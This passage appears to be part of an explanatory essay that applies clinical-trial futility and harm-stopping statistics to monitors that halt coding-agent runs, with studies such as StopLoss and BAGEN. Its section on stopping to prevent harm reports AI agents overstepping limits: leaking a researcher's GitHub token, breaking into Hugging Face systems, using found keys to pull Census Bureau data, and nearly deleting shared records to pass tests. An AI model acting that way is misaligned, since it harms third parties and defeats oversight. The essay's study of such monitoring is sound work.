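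This argument works only if "20%" means a one in five chance of success. But if the drug works as planned, a trial with a conditional power of 20% under the current trend at the halfway look has a 69% chance of success. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculated the false-negative rate for a trial with 90% power that stops whenever conditional power under the current trend is below 20%. The rate rises from 10% to 14.7% with two looks, 23.8% with four and 30.6% with six, counting the final analysis as a look.

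Early looks are especially likely to stop a trial of a drug that works. With six equally spaced looks, the first comes after a sixth of the data, and the current-trend rule then stops any trial with a z below 0.49. About one in five trials of a drug that works as planned will fall below that threshold by chance.

### LUME-Lung 2

LUME-Lung 2 tested the cancer drug nintedanib in previously treated patients with a common form of lung cancer. Everyone received the chemotherapy drug pemetrexed plus either nintedanib or a placebo. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died, as judged by a central panel of reviewers. The investigators planned for 713 events (progressions or deaths), which would give 90% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.78, meaning that at any given time, patients on nintedanib progressed or died at 78% of the placebo group's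 rate.

The plan included one interim analysis about halfway through the trial, with a guideline to consider stopping if conditional power under the current trend fell below 0.20. The investigators used the treating doctors' judgements of progression for that analysis because the central panel had reviewed only the patients whose disease had progressed.

On 14 March 2011, after 346 events, the hazard ratio was 0.92. Conditional power under the current trend was 0.103, and the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping enrolment for futility. Enrolment ended in June, and the investigators discontinued the placebo in July. When they locked the database for the primary analysis a year later, the trial had 713 patients and 498 events confirmed by the central panel. The analysis found a statistically significant benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99, p =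 0.0435).

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues worked backwards from the published figures to an interim z of about 0.733 at an information fraction of 0.485. Under the current trend, the expected final z is 1.05, well short of 1.96. Under the planned effect, θ is 3.24 and the calculation becomes

Φ( (0.733 × √0.485 + 3.24 × 0.515 − 1.96) / √0.515 ) = 0.62

The trial had a 62% chance of success if nintedanib worked as well as the investigators had hoped, which meant a hazard ratio of 0.78. The interim data had not ruled out that effect, because with 346 events, a hazard ratio of 0.92 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 1.14.

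The reversal had other possible causes. In a retrospective analysis, Lesaffre and colleagues recalculated conditional power at seven points between 10% and 70% of the events. Conditional power based on the treating doctors' judgements fell below 0.20 only at the point when the board happened to look. They also pointed to differences between the doctors' and the panel's judgements, imbalances between the groups, and chance. They suggested using more than one outcome and a lower threshold.

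One trial cannot show that the rule was bad, because outcomes given a 10% chance should happen 10% of the time. The final result was also only just significant. The rule's error rates are better evidence. For a trial with 90% power, applying the 0.20 threshold at those seven points to forecasts based on the current trend would raise the false-negative rate from 10% to about 40%. If the forecasts assumed the planned effect instead, the rate would be 10.3%.

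### Avoiding the choice of an effect

Using the planned effect has a drawback of its own, which is that the plan may be a fantasy. Investigators tend to be optimistic when they design a trial, and a rule that keeps assuming a large benefit will keep a useless drug in testing for a long time. Reverse conditional power avoids the choice by turning the question around. It supposes that the trial will end with a z of exactly 1.96, just reaching significance, and asks how often such a trial would have looked at least as bad as this one does now:

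reverse conditional power = Φ( (z√t − 1.96t) / √(t(1 − t)) )

The formula doesn't include θ because fixing the final z makes it unnecessary. A common rule stops the trial when the formula gives a value of 0.025 or less. In LUME-Lung 2 the value was 0.189, so the trial would have continued. The rule reduces power only slightly. With six looks, a trial with 90% power has a false-negative rate of 11.2% under this rule, compared with 30.6% under the current-trend rule.

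These are the results of applying each rule once, halfway through a trial with 90% power, calculated from the formulas above.

| Rule | Stops if z is below | Useless drugs stopped | Drugs that work as planned stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power 0.20, current trend | 0.97 | 83% | 9% |
| Reverse conditional power 0.025 | 0 | 50% | 1.1% |
| Conditional power 0.20, planned effect | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% |

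The current-trend rule is very good at stopping trials of useless drugs, which may be why people like it. Some of the 9% would have failed anyway, and whether 9% is too high depends on what the drug is for and what else there is to test.

Predictive power is a Bayesian compromise. The statistician starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of θ seems before the trial, updates it with the interim data, and averages conditional power over the updated distribution. In the halfway example with a z of 0.3, a prior centred on the planned value of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a predictive power of 20%, between the 36% and the 1% calculated earlier. A flat prior, which treats every value of θ as equally plausible, gives 6%.

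With a flat prior, predictive power and reverse conditional power have the same formula, so the two methods differ only in the threshold. Ciolino and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the usual range for predictive power. With its value of 0.189, LUME-Lung 2 would have continued under a threshold of 0.1 and stopped under 0.2, so a better formula would not have protected it from a badly chosen threshold.

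### Spending the allowance for false negatives

Beta spending works like alpha spending, except that the function divides the allowed false-negative rate among the looks, and the statistician uses it to calculate a lower boundary for z at each one. The trial stops for futility if z falls below that boundary. The lower boundary meets the upper one at the final analysis, so every trial ends with a conclusion of either benefit or no benefit.

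In a popular family of functions, a single parameter, γ, controls how early the spending happens. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculated the boundaries for a trial with 85% power and four equally spaced looks. The last column compares the planned number of patients with the 1,000 that a trial would need without interim looks.

| γ | Lower boundary at the first look | Useless drugs stopped at the first look | Drugs that work as planned stopped at the first look | Patients planned |
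|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (cautious) | −1.06 | 14% | 0.5% | 1,040 |
| −2 (moderate) | −0.60 | 27% | 1.5% | 1,080 |
| +2 (aggressive) | 0.28 | 61% | 6.8% | 1,390 |

With the aggressive setting, a trial can stop after a quarter of its patients even though the new treatment is slightly ahead. To keep 85% power despite these early stops, the trial must plan for about 34% more patients than with the cautious setting. If the drug is useless, the aggressive plan still uses fewer patients on average, roughly 550 against 650, because most of those trials end at the first look, but it uses more if the drug works. ACTIV-1, which tested immune treatments in hospitalised COVID-19 patients, used the moderate setting. A new and dangerous epidemic may justify a more aggressive setting than usual, though Ortega‐Villa and colleagues note that opinions vary.

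Cautious futility boundaries shorten a trial only slightly when the difference between groups stays near zero. SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke, planned for 1,400 patients and four interim analyses. At the first, after about 500 patients, the committee could consider stopping for futility only if the p-value was 0.949 or higher, meaning that the two groups had almost identical outcomes. By the fourth, the threshold had fallen to 0.293. The trial stopped at that analysis, after enrolling 1,151 patients, with good outcomes in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group.

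Many investigators skip these calculations. According to *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs* (Li, Herrmann and Rauch, 2020), a common choice is to stop if the one-sided p-value is above 0.5, which means that the new treatment is doing worse than the control. At least one software package used this as its default. Li, Herrmann and Rauch propose setting the boundary from the errors that investigators will accept. One of their examples has 140 patients, one interim analysis halfway through, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a treatment that works as planned. The best boundary in that example is 0.33. It stops 67% of useless treatments, compared with 50% for a boundary of 0.5, but the chance of wrongly stopping a treatment that works as planned rises from about 2% to 5%.

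Li and colleagues also warn that these guarantees hold only for the effect used in the calculation. If the real benefit is smaller, the rule will stop more trials that should have continued. They recommend using the smallest benefit that would matter to patients rather than the benefit the investigators expect.

### Binding and non-binding rules

A binding futility rule requires the investigators to stop when the trial crosses the boundary, while a non-binding rule lets them continue. The difference matters because stopping for futility also prevents some false positives. A few trials of a useless drug look bad early but would reach significance by luck if they continued. If the rule is binding, the statistician can offset this reduction in false positives by making the threshold for benefit slightly easier to reach. But if the investigators then ignore the rule, the false-positive rate will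 exceed 5%.

In its draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, asks investigators to specify and justify their futility rules in advance. It generally recommends non-binding rules because, it says, the decision is "usually not an algorithmic process" and may have to take in safety or other outcomes. Non-binding rules are already much more common in practice. SHINE and LUME-Lung 2 both used them, so LUME-Lung 2's board could have let the trial continue.

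E20 does not appear to be final yet. ICH endorsed the draft for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the FDA's version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labelled "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists only one final guideline from the June 2026 assembly, an annex on good clinical practice. The next assembly was due in mid-November. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that ICH announced on 19 November that it had adopted a guideline on drug stability testing, but there is no confirmation that it also adopted E20.

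### How often investigators set the rules in advance

In practice, trials often stop for futility without a predefined rule. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) covers 52 trials that reported stopping for futility. Investigators had planned at least one interim analysis in 38 trials (73%) and had not planned any in six. The reports of the other eight don't include this information. Reasons for the unplanned analyses included funding trouble and disappointing results from another study. In 30 of the 52 trials (58%), the investigators had defined no stopping rule, and only five reports mentioned conditional power as a possible criterion.

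The explanations given afterwards were also poor. Two-thirds of the reports gave no statistics to support the claim of futility, and two described no interim analysis. Eleven gave a value for conditional power, but only two of those stated the assumption about future patients used to calculate it. As the halfway example shows, changing that assumption can lower conditional power from 36% to 1%.

Walter and colleagues could calculate conditional power themselves for 25 of the other trials. Assuming the current trend continued, it was below 15% in 23 of them, so most of the decisions look reasonable. Assuming the planned effect was real, it was below 15% in only eight and above 50% in six. But the planned effects may well have been too optimistic, since they are often much larger than the effects trials find. The survey may also make practice look worse than it was, because only four trials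 had published protocols and the researchers did not ask the investigators about rules missing from the reports.

Trials that stop for futility also tend to underestimate the treatment's effect, for the same reason that trials stopped for benefit overestimate it. Walter and colleagues worry that a disappointing result can have a "freezing" effect, making further trials of the treatment less likely.

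### An agent's run compared with a trial

The distinction between the two kinds of futility also applies to coding agents. An agent that needs a password it doesn't have is like ACTIV-4B, because its attempt cannot show whether it is able to fix the bug, and someone outside has to change the conditions. An agent that has everything it needs and still fails is closer to AIDSVAX. Its failure may be informative if it rules out an explanation of the bug that the user believed.

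The formulas carry over much less well, because no one designs an agent's run around an expected rate of progress that could take the place of θ. The nearest substitute is the agent's success rate on similar tasks, which could serve as a starting point, as a prior does for predictive power. Extrapolating from the run is even riskier than in a trial. A drug's expected lead grows steadily with the number of patients, whereas an agent may spend forty steps reading files with every test still failing and then fix everything in one edit. Under a current-trend rule, the run would look hopeless until that edit.

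An agent's run also lacks a final sample size, which matters as much here as it did for alpha spending. With a z of 0.3 and the planned effect, conditional power is 36% when half the data are in but less than 0.001% when 90% are in. An agent's monitor would have no basis for using one figure over the other.

The biggest practical difference between trials and agent runs is that wrongly stopping a run usually does less harm. Investigators who abandon a drug that works may lose it for years, but a user can replace a stopped run with a new one, provided the first has done nothing that needs undoing. It can therefore make sense to stop a run at a higher chance of success than would justify stopping a trial. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of success and would cost $4 to finish, while a new run would cost $5 and succeed 60% of the time. Finishing the old run costs about $13 per expected success,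 and starting again costs about $8. The user should restart, although a trial with a 30% chance of success would continue under the usual threshold of 10–20%.

But the 60% has to be the chance of success on this particular task, and a run that is going badly is evidence that the task is hard. If a new run would succeed only 25% of the time, it would cost $20 per expected success, and the user should let the old run finish.

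## Predicting that a coding agent will fail

Whether to continue a struggling run or start a new one depends on each option's probability of success, which the user doesn't know. Researchers have tried to estimate a run's chances from the agent's own forecasts, the internal activity of its model, easily computed statistics about its output, and the text of its recent steps. Each method has reduced waste in at least some tests. However, several studies from late 2026 argue that these predictions mostly reflect how hard the task is. If so, they are a poor guide to whether a new run would do better.

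### When a run is worth finishing

Suppose a solved task is worth V to the user, the current run has a probability p of solving it, and finishing the run will cost c on average. If the only alternative is to give up, the run should continue as long as

p × V > c

Money already spent does not appear in the rule because stopping will not recover it. For example, a run on a task worth $50 may have already cost $30 and need about $4 more. If it has a 10% chance of success, finishing is worth $5 on average, so the run should continue, even though spending $34 for a 10% chance would not have been worthwhile at the outset. If the chance is 6%, finishing is worth only $3 on average, so the run should stop. The break-even probability is c/V, which is 8% here.

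But the user does not have to commit the whole $4 at once. Suppose the next 50 cents pays for a test that exposes 80% of the runs that are going to fail. Out of 100 runs with a 6% chance of success, the 6 that will succeed and about 19 that will fail pass the test, and each costs another $3.50 to finish. The total cost is about $137 and the 6 solved tasks are worth $300, so paying for the test makes sense even at 6%. The cost c should therefore account for the option to stop later.

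If a new run could replace the old one, the old run needs a much higher chance of success to be worth continuing. A new run that would cost $5 and succeed 40% of the time is worth 0.4 × $50 − $5 = $15. Finishing the old run costs another $4, so its chance of success must be above 38%, rather than 8%, for it to be worth more than $15.

To apply the rule, a monitor has to estimate p. Most studies instead report AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't show whether the runs with the highest failure scores have a 5% or a 30% chance of success. At the most cautious setting of Wang and colleagues' monitor, 24% of the stopped runs would have succeeded. If a task is worth $50, a 24% chance of completing it is worth $12, so stopping such a run is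 a mistake unless finishing it would cost more than $12.

### Asking the agent

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can forecast the resources they will need. They let five models finish their tasks, then replayed each recorded run and asked the same model at every turn how much more it would need. The model had to answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Because the questions came after the runs, they could not affect the work. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a box-pushing puzzle, a set of search questions and a warehouse simulation.

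Stopping runs when the verdict was "impossible" saved 28–64% of the tokens in failing runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. These ranges include tasks other than coding, and the SWE-bench part had only 64 runs per model.

The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On failing runs that had used 60% of their budget, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and they reliably recognised failure only in the last fifth of the budget. The savings were still large, probably because a single early prediction of "impossible" is enough to end a run.

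Being better at coding did not make a model better at forecasting. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most SWE-bench tasks, 72%, but its predicted ranges contained the true remaining cost only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 58%, and its ranges contained the true cost 44% of the time. Training a small model raised its accuracy on the yes-or-no question from 25.5% to about 90%, but its ranges contained the true cost at most 47% of the time. An agent's prediction that a task is impossible is therefore more useful than its estimate of the remaining cost.

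### Reading the model's activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which may contain signs of trouble that don't appear in its written output. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple linear formula, called a probe, to these numbers. After each of an agent's first six rounds, the probe calculates a failure score from the numbers at the end of the agent's latest action. The run stops if the score passes that round's threshold.

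Six checks bring back the problem of repeated looks, so Ruan and colleagues set a target for the whole run, such as keeping 90% of successes. They then searched 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted number of lost successes among the six checks. This resembles alpha spending, except that past runs determine the division.

At the 90% target, the largest saving was 60.2% of generated tokens, from a small Qwen model playing a text-based crafting game, where the best single check saved 40.1%. The smallest was 24.7%, from a Llama model in a simulated online shop. At the 97% target, the largest saving fell to 31.6%. Proving that a monitor meets a stricter target also takes more data. The calculation that gave a minimum of 59 successful runs for E-valuator gives 149 for a 98% target and 299 for 99%.

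Ruan and colleagues did not test coding, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not give customers of Claude and GPT. The probes did well after one round, whereas scores based on the agent's behaviour became useful only around the third or fourth. Early in a run, a probe may therefore be detecting a difficult task more than a mistake by the agent.

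### Cheap signals from the output

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to save energy on laptops that run models locally, so the monitor itself has to use almost no energy. It uses information that the software already produces at each step: the ten tokens the model was least sure of, the length of the output, and how much of the output repeats the previous step. A set of small decision trees uses this information to predict whether the agent will fail. It makes this prediction only once, at a step chosen in advance.

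Pham and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a MacBook and predicted failure on SWE-bench Verified with an AUC of 0.6–0.7 during the first ten steps. Stopping runs at step 5 if they were predicted to fail could cut wasted energy by 18–19% while losing less than 5% of the successes. They counted the energy used by wrongly stopped runs as wasted, so this figure accounts for part of the harm from false stops.

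The agent solved only 94 of the 500 tasks, so even a monitor that stopped runs at random would usually be right. Wang and colleagues adapted AgentStop to check at every step and tried it on Qwen3.6-27B, which solves two-thirds of the tasks. With a limit of 5% on false stops, it saved 12.5% of the tokens. A rule that only counted steps saved 11.4%, so AgentStop's other signals added very little on this stronger agent. Wang and colleagues' own monitor saved 20.4%.

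### StopLoss: learning from the last three steps

The monitor that Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *StopLoss* reads only the record of the run, so it can watch any agent. To train it, they collected completed runs by OpenAI's models on 4,867 programming tasks. They already knew whether each run had succeeded and used the outcome to label moments within it:

- "Abort" for every moment in a failed run.
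- "Deliver" for the last two steps of a successful run.
- "Continue" for earlier moments in a successful run.

These labels are crude. If an agent works sensibly for 30 steps and ruins its patch on the 31st, all 30 good steps get the label "abort". The monitor needs enough runs to learn from that it can pick out which situations usually precede failure.

The monitor checks the agent at step 5 and every three steps after that. Each time, it receives the step number and the last three actions with their results, but not the original bug report. Its failure score is the probability it assigns to "abort" rather than to either of the other two labels. It writes no explanation, which keeps the cost of each check to about $0.00024. The main version averages the scores of five trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

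Liang and colleagues set the threshold from the highest score of each successful run, as in E-valuator but without its safety margin. They had 90 such runs and put the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores, which would have stopped 4 of the 90 runs, within their 5% limit.

On SWE-bench Verified, with OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, training raised the monitor's AUC from 0.49 to 0.62. The AUC compares only runs that had spent similar amounts, so the monitor could not score well just by flagging long runs. An AUC of 0.62 is still weak. Given one run that will fail and one that will succeed, the monitor gives the worse score to the successful run about two times in five. With a cautious threshold, StopLoss stopped only 6 of the 119 runs that would have failed, along with 3 of the 306 that would have succeeded.

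Three of the runs show what the scores detect. In a correct stop, the agent was still investigating nested mathematical sums at step 17, and the score reached 0.894, above the threshold of 0.876. Stopping there saved 22.5 cents of the run's 30.6-cent cost. In a missed failure, the score never passed 0.550, because the agent's own tests had passed and it was ready to submit a wrong patch. In the false stop, the score reached 0.955 at step 20 while the agent was struggling with a frozen terminal, but the agent would have recovered and fixed the bug.

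### When a monitor pays for itself

Suppose a set of runs costs C in total and solves N tasks. A monitor avoids a share g of that cost by stopping runs, adds a share m for its own checks, and stops a share r of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task changes from C/N to

(C − gC + mC) / (N − rN) = C/N × (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This is an improvement only if 1 − g + m is less than 1 − r, which gives Liang and colleagues' break-even condition:

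g > m + r

In the test with GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss avoided about 7% of the cost, but its checks added back 1.5% and it lost 1% of the successes. The cost per solved task fell by 4.5%.

A more accurate monitor can do worse. Liang and colleagues also gave the same three-step extracts to large general-purpose models and asked them for a probability of failure. Claude Opus 5, watching runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, had the best AUC in the study, 0.747. It caught 32% of the failing runs and stopped 4.3% of the successful ones, which avoided 16.0% of the cost of the runs. But its checks cost about 8 cents each and added 44.9%. The cost per solved task was therefore

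(1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) = 1.35

times what it had been, a rise of 35%. If the checks had been free, the same decisions would have lowered it by 12%. On SWE-bench Pro, checks by Opus 5 did pay for themselves, and the cost per solved task fell by 26.5%.

The break-even condition puts a low price on a lost success. It assumes that the user can replace one for the average cost of a solved task, which is reasonable for someone with an endless supply of interchangeable tasks. Someone who needs these particular bugs fixed should count each lost success at its full value, V. The net saving, (g − m)C, then has to exceed the value lost, rNV, and the condition becomes

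g > m + r × V / (C/N)

With GPT-5.6 Luna, a solved task cost about 9 cents on average. StopLoss saved about $1.55 in total but lost three successes, so it saved roughly 50 cents for each success lost. A user who values each fix at $50 would lose far more than they saved. When runs are this cheap, letting them finish is better unless something useful follows the stop.

### A threshold that failed on another benchmark

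Liang and colleagues aimed to stop no more than 5% of successful runs in every setting. The results were far apart.

| Agent's model and benchmark | AUC | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 0.622 | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | 0.614 | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | 0.561 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
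| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | 0.579 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The two GPT-5.6 Luna rows have the same threshold and almost the same AUC, but on Pro the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. This loss isn't visible in the AUC or in the cost per solved task, which fell by 24%. A team watching only that cost would think the monitor was working very well.

Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs contributed, since each check is another chance to cross the threshold. But a typical successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, which adds only one check, at step 14, and that seems too little to explain such a large difference. They also suggest that the monitor scored successful runs differently on Pro, which was probably the larger cause. When they set a new threshold for Claude Sonnet 4.6 using some runs from both benchmarks, the monitor still exceeded the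 5% limit on Pro. The Pro tasks came from only three repositories, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

### What should follow a stop

After a futility stop, the scaffold can hand the task back or try again. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculated when trying again increases the number of tasks solved. Suppose 50 of 100 runs would succeed, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. It flags 45 failing runs and 5 that would have succeeded. Restarting all 50 loses those 5 successes, so with the same monitor accuracy, the net result depends on how often the new runs succeed. If none do, the user ends up with 5 fewer solved tasks. If 10% do, the total is unchanged, and if 80% do, the user gains 35.

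Under their formula, restarting increases the number of solved tasks only if a new run's chance of success is higher than the share of alarms that are wrong. This assumes that the checks use none of the budget and that the new run starts from a clean copy of the code.

Wang and colleagues' results show how demanding the rule can be. At their monitor's loosest setting, about 41 of every 100 stopped runs would have succeeded. Their figures imply that restarting those tasks from scratch succeeded about 42 times in 100. The restarts gained almost nothing because the stopped tasks were harder than average.

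FailFast–RestartSmart keeps the code edits from the stopped run and discards its conversation. After an alarm, the scaffold lets the old run continue until it has made an edit and then gone five steps without another, to avoid saving a half-finished repair. The new agent starts with the original code and receives the old edits as a patch it can inspect, apply or ignore, with a warning that nobody has verified them. Wang and colleagues avoided written summaries of the old run because these tended to lead the new agent into the same faulty reasoning.

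The table compares the options for Qwen3.6-27B at the loosest setting. The share solved after handing back is calculated from the reported rates, assuming nobody makes another attempt.

| What follows an alarm | Tasks solved | Tokens used, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the run continues | 66.6% | same |
| Hand the task back unsolved | about 51% | −49% |
| Restart from scratch | 66.8% | +18% |
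| Restart with the old edits | 71.8% | +44% |

If an ordinary run costs $1, restarting with the old edits solves about 21 more tasks per 100 than handing them back to humans and costs $93 more, or roughly $4.40 per additional task solved. That is cheap if a fix is worth $50. Compared with letting every run continue, each additional task solved costs about $8.40. In both comparisons, restarting is worth paying for only if a new run can get past whatever stopped the old one, which it can't do if, for example, a password is missing.

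### A hard task or a bad run?

A monitor can get a high AUC by recognising difficult tasks, even if it cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* and two other studies from autumn 2026 check for this problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a monitor's accuracy remains when the successful and failed runs come from the same model on the same task.

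Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found almost nothing early in a run that could predict which attempts at the same task would fail. They analysed 147,002 recorded runs, including many repeated attempts at the same tasks. After 20,000 tokens, a simple model that combined features of the bug report with counts of the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.61 across all tasks, but only about 0.50, no better than guessing, between attempts at the same task. They also adapted Wang and colleagues' monitor, trained it on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, and again got 0.50. For comparison, they predicted each run's outcome from the success rate of other attempts at its task. This had an AUC of 0.97 across tasks, although it cannot distinguish two attempts at the same task.

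If a monitor's predictions depend only on how hard the task is, a user who plans to give up on hard tasks could use the same information before the run starts and also save the first 20,000 tokens.

Restarting also did badly in simulations by Srinivasan and colleagues, which replaced a stopped run with another recorded attempt at the same task. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, stopping at 20,000 leaves 55,000 for the new attempt, so an attempt that needs 60,000 runs out. In the four combinations of model and scaffold, restarting the half of runs with the lowest scores reduced the share of tasks solved by 5 to 8 percentage points. Across all the budgets and thresholds they tried, letting the run continue solved more tasks for fewer tokens in 216 of 224 comparisons.

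These results are strong evidence against restarting from scratch after an early alarm, and Wang and colleagues' gain of 0.2 points from such restarts is consistent with them. They are weaker evidence against FailFast–RestartSmart. After 20,000 tokens, only a third of the runs in the main dataset had edited any code, so there was little to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. Wang and colleagues' monitor waits until about step 20 and, unlike the adapted version, was also trained on tests of unfinished patches. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test restarts that keep the old edits. However, Wang and colleagues report accuracy only across tasks, so their monitor may also depend heavily on task difficulty. In the main dataset, the simple model's AUC between attempts at the same task rose to 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but only 23% of the runs were still going by then.

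*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) adds the choice of model as a cause. For a given bug, knowing which model had made the attempt predicted failure better than the monitors did. A small test with repeated runs gave mixed results like METR's, so restarts could help, but only when a bad run caused the failure. If the model is too weak for the task, the scaffold should switch to a stronger one or hand the task back, but current monitors cannot distinguish this case from a bad run.

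Restarts can work when someone knows where the run went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used measured success rates to find points at which starting again was better than continuing. Of 240 real restarts from such points, at step 7 on average, 39% succeeded, compared with 26% for continuing. A live monitor would not have those measurements. When language models chose the restart points, the expected success rate fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, including a fall of 7 points with GPT-6 Astra.

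A restart rule that works for one agent may harm another. Jain and Vedam gave mini-SWE-agent 30 model calls per task and tested a rule that restarted any unsolved run after 16. On the seven tasks used to choose the rule, it raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 percentage points, a gain that came from a single failed run. The rule lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate by 42 points because that model often needed more than 16 calls to find a fix.

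Jain and Vedam then made 103 comparisons between continuing and restarting, but their data could not establish which was better in any of them. They had only five runs per task for each model, which was probably too little data to detect a difference. Collecting enough would be expensive. To show that a run's chance of success is below the 8% break-even point in the $50 example, their method would need 53 failures and no successes on the same task. A team would have to combine results from different tasks to get that many, and would then need to separate the difficulty of the tasks from the quality of the runs.

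## Stopping to prevent harm

When a futility monitor misjudges a run, the user loses some money or a fix the agent would have found. An agent that is making progress can do far more damage. In the auth.ts job, deleting the shared database records would have made the tests pass, so a stopping rule based only on progress would have let the agent delete them.

### What counts as harm

Harm, for a coding agent, is any loss that remains after the user throws away everything the run produced and pays the bill. By this test, thirty useless edits to auth.ts are waste, because the user can discard them and start again from the original code. Even a $10,000 bill for such a run is waste, and a budget is the right protection against it. Harm takes four main forms:

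- **Lost data.** The agent deletes or overwrites something that has no good copy.
- **Exposed secrets.** According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub token, a key to the researcher's account, in a public repository.
- **Damage to other people's systems.** In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
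- **Work outside the permitted scope.** OpenAI has confirmed that its agents used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau.

The last kind counts even if nobody loses anything. TechSpot reports that the agents stole no confidential federal records, but somebody had to investigate to find that out.

Longer runs are more dangerous because they contain more actions. If one action in 10,000 does damage, a run of 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of harm, and a run of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that the persistence of a model trained for long tasks gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Limited use inside the company revealed kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

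### Why trials ask for less evidence of harm

Investigators who stop a clinical trial because the treatment works will change what doctors prescribe, so their evidence has to convince people who weren't involved in the trial. To stop for harm, they need only enough evidence that participants should not continue the treatment. Although stopping for harm by mistake may deprive patients of a useful drug, failing to stop when the treatment is harmful injures the volunteers taking it.

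The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, built this difference into the rules of its hormone trial, which gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Many doctors hoped hormones would prevent heart disease, but there was also reason to fear they caused breast cancer. *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, a later analysis of the same women, explains that the investigators therefore made heart disease the main measure of benefit and breast cancer the main measure of harm.

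They used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries in both directions but accepted a 2.5% chance of a false finding of benefit and a 5% chance of a false finding of breast cancer. With these allowances, the O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function requires a z of 2.96 to stop for benefit and 2.54 to stop for harm at a first look halfway through a trial. Some trials widen the gap, for instance by keeping the Haybittle–Peto threshold of 3 for benefit and using 2 for harm.

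The monitoring board used a milder option before it recommended stopping. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, an account of an Estonian hormone trial that ran at the same time, reports that in 2000 and 2001 the American board recommended telling the women that protection against heart disease was no longer likely. It also recommended continuing the trial, because the overall balance of benefits and harms was still uncertain. On 31 May 2002, the z-score for breast cancer reached 3.19 in the harmful direction, past its boundary of 2.32, and the board recommended stopping. The women had been in the trial for an average of 5.2 years out of a planned 8.5.

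| Outcome | Hazard ratio, hormones against placebo | Change per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 5 fewer |
| Global index | 1.15 | 19 more |

The global index counts the first serious event each woman had, including death from other causes. The board needed it because a drug that causes some cancers may still be worth taking if it prevents more heart attacks. The index's z value was only 1.62 towards harm. A z value of that size towards benefit would never justify a claim of benefit, but the board used the index only to support the breast cancer result. The breast cancer evidence was not overwhelming either, since the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio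 ran from 1.00 to 1.59. The z value for breast cancer was higher than this interval suggests because the monitoring test gave more weight to cancers that appeared later.

A lower threshold for harm produces more false alarms, and so does watching for more kinds of harm. The hormone trial's investigators monitored seven outcomes besides breast cancer and divided a 5% allowance for false alarms among them, which left about 0.7% for each. As a result, the increase in heart disease never crossed its boundary, although its 95% confidence interval (1.02 to 1.63) did not include 1, the value for no effect. A monitor that checks for fifty kinds of suspicious behaviour by an agent has the same problem. The investigators made their monitoring most sensitive to the harm that people already had reason to expect, which for a coding agent would probably be the loss of live data.

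### A better heart rhythm and more deaths

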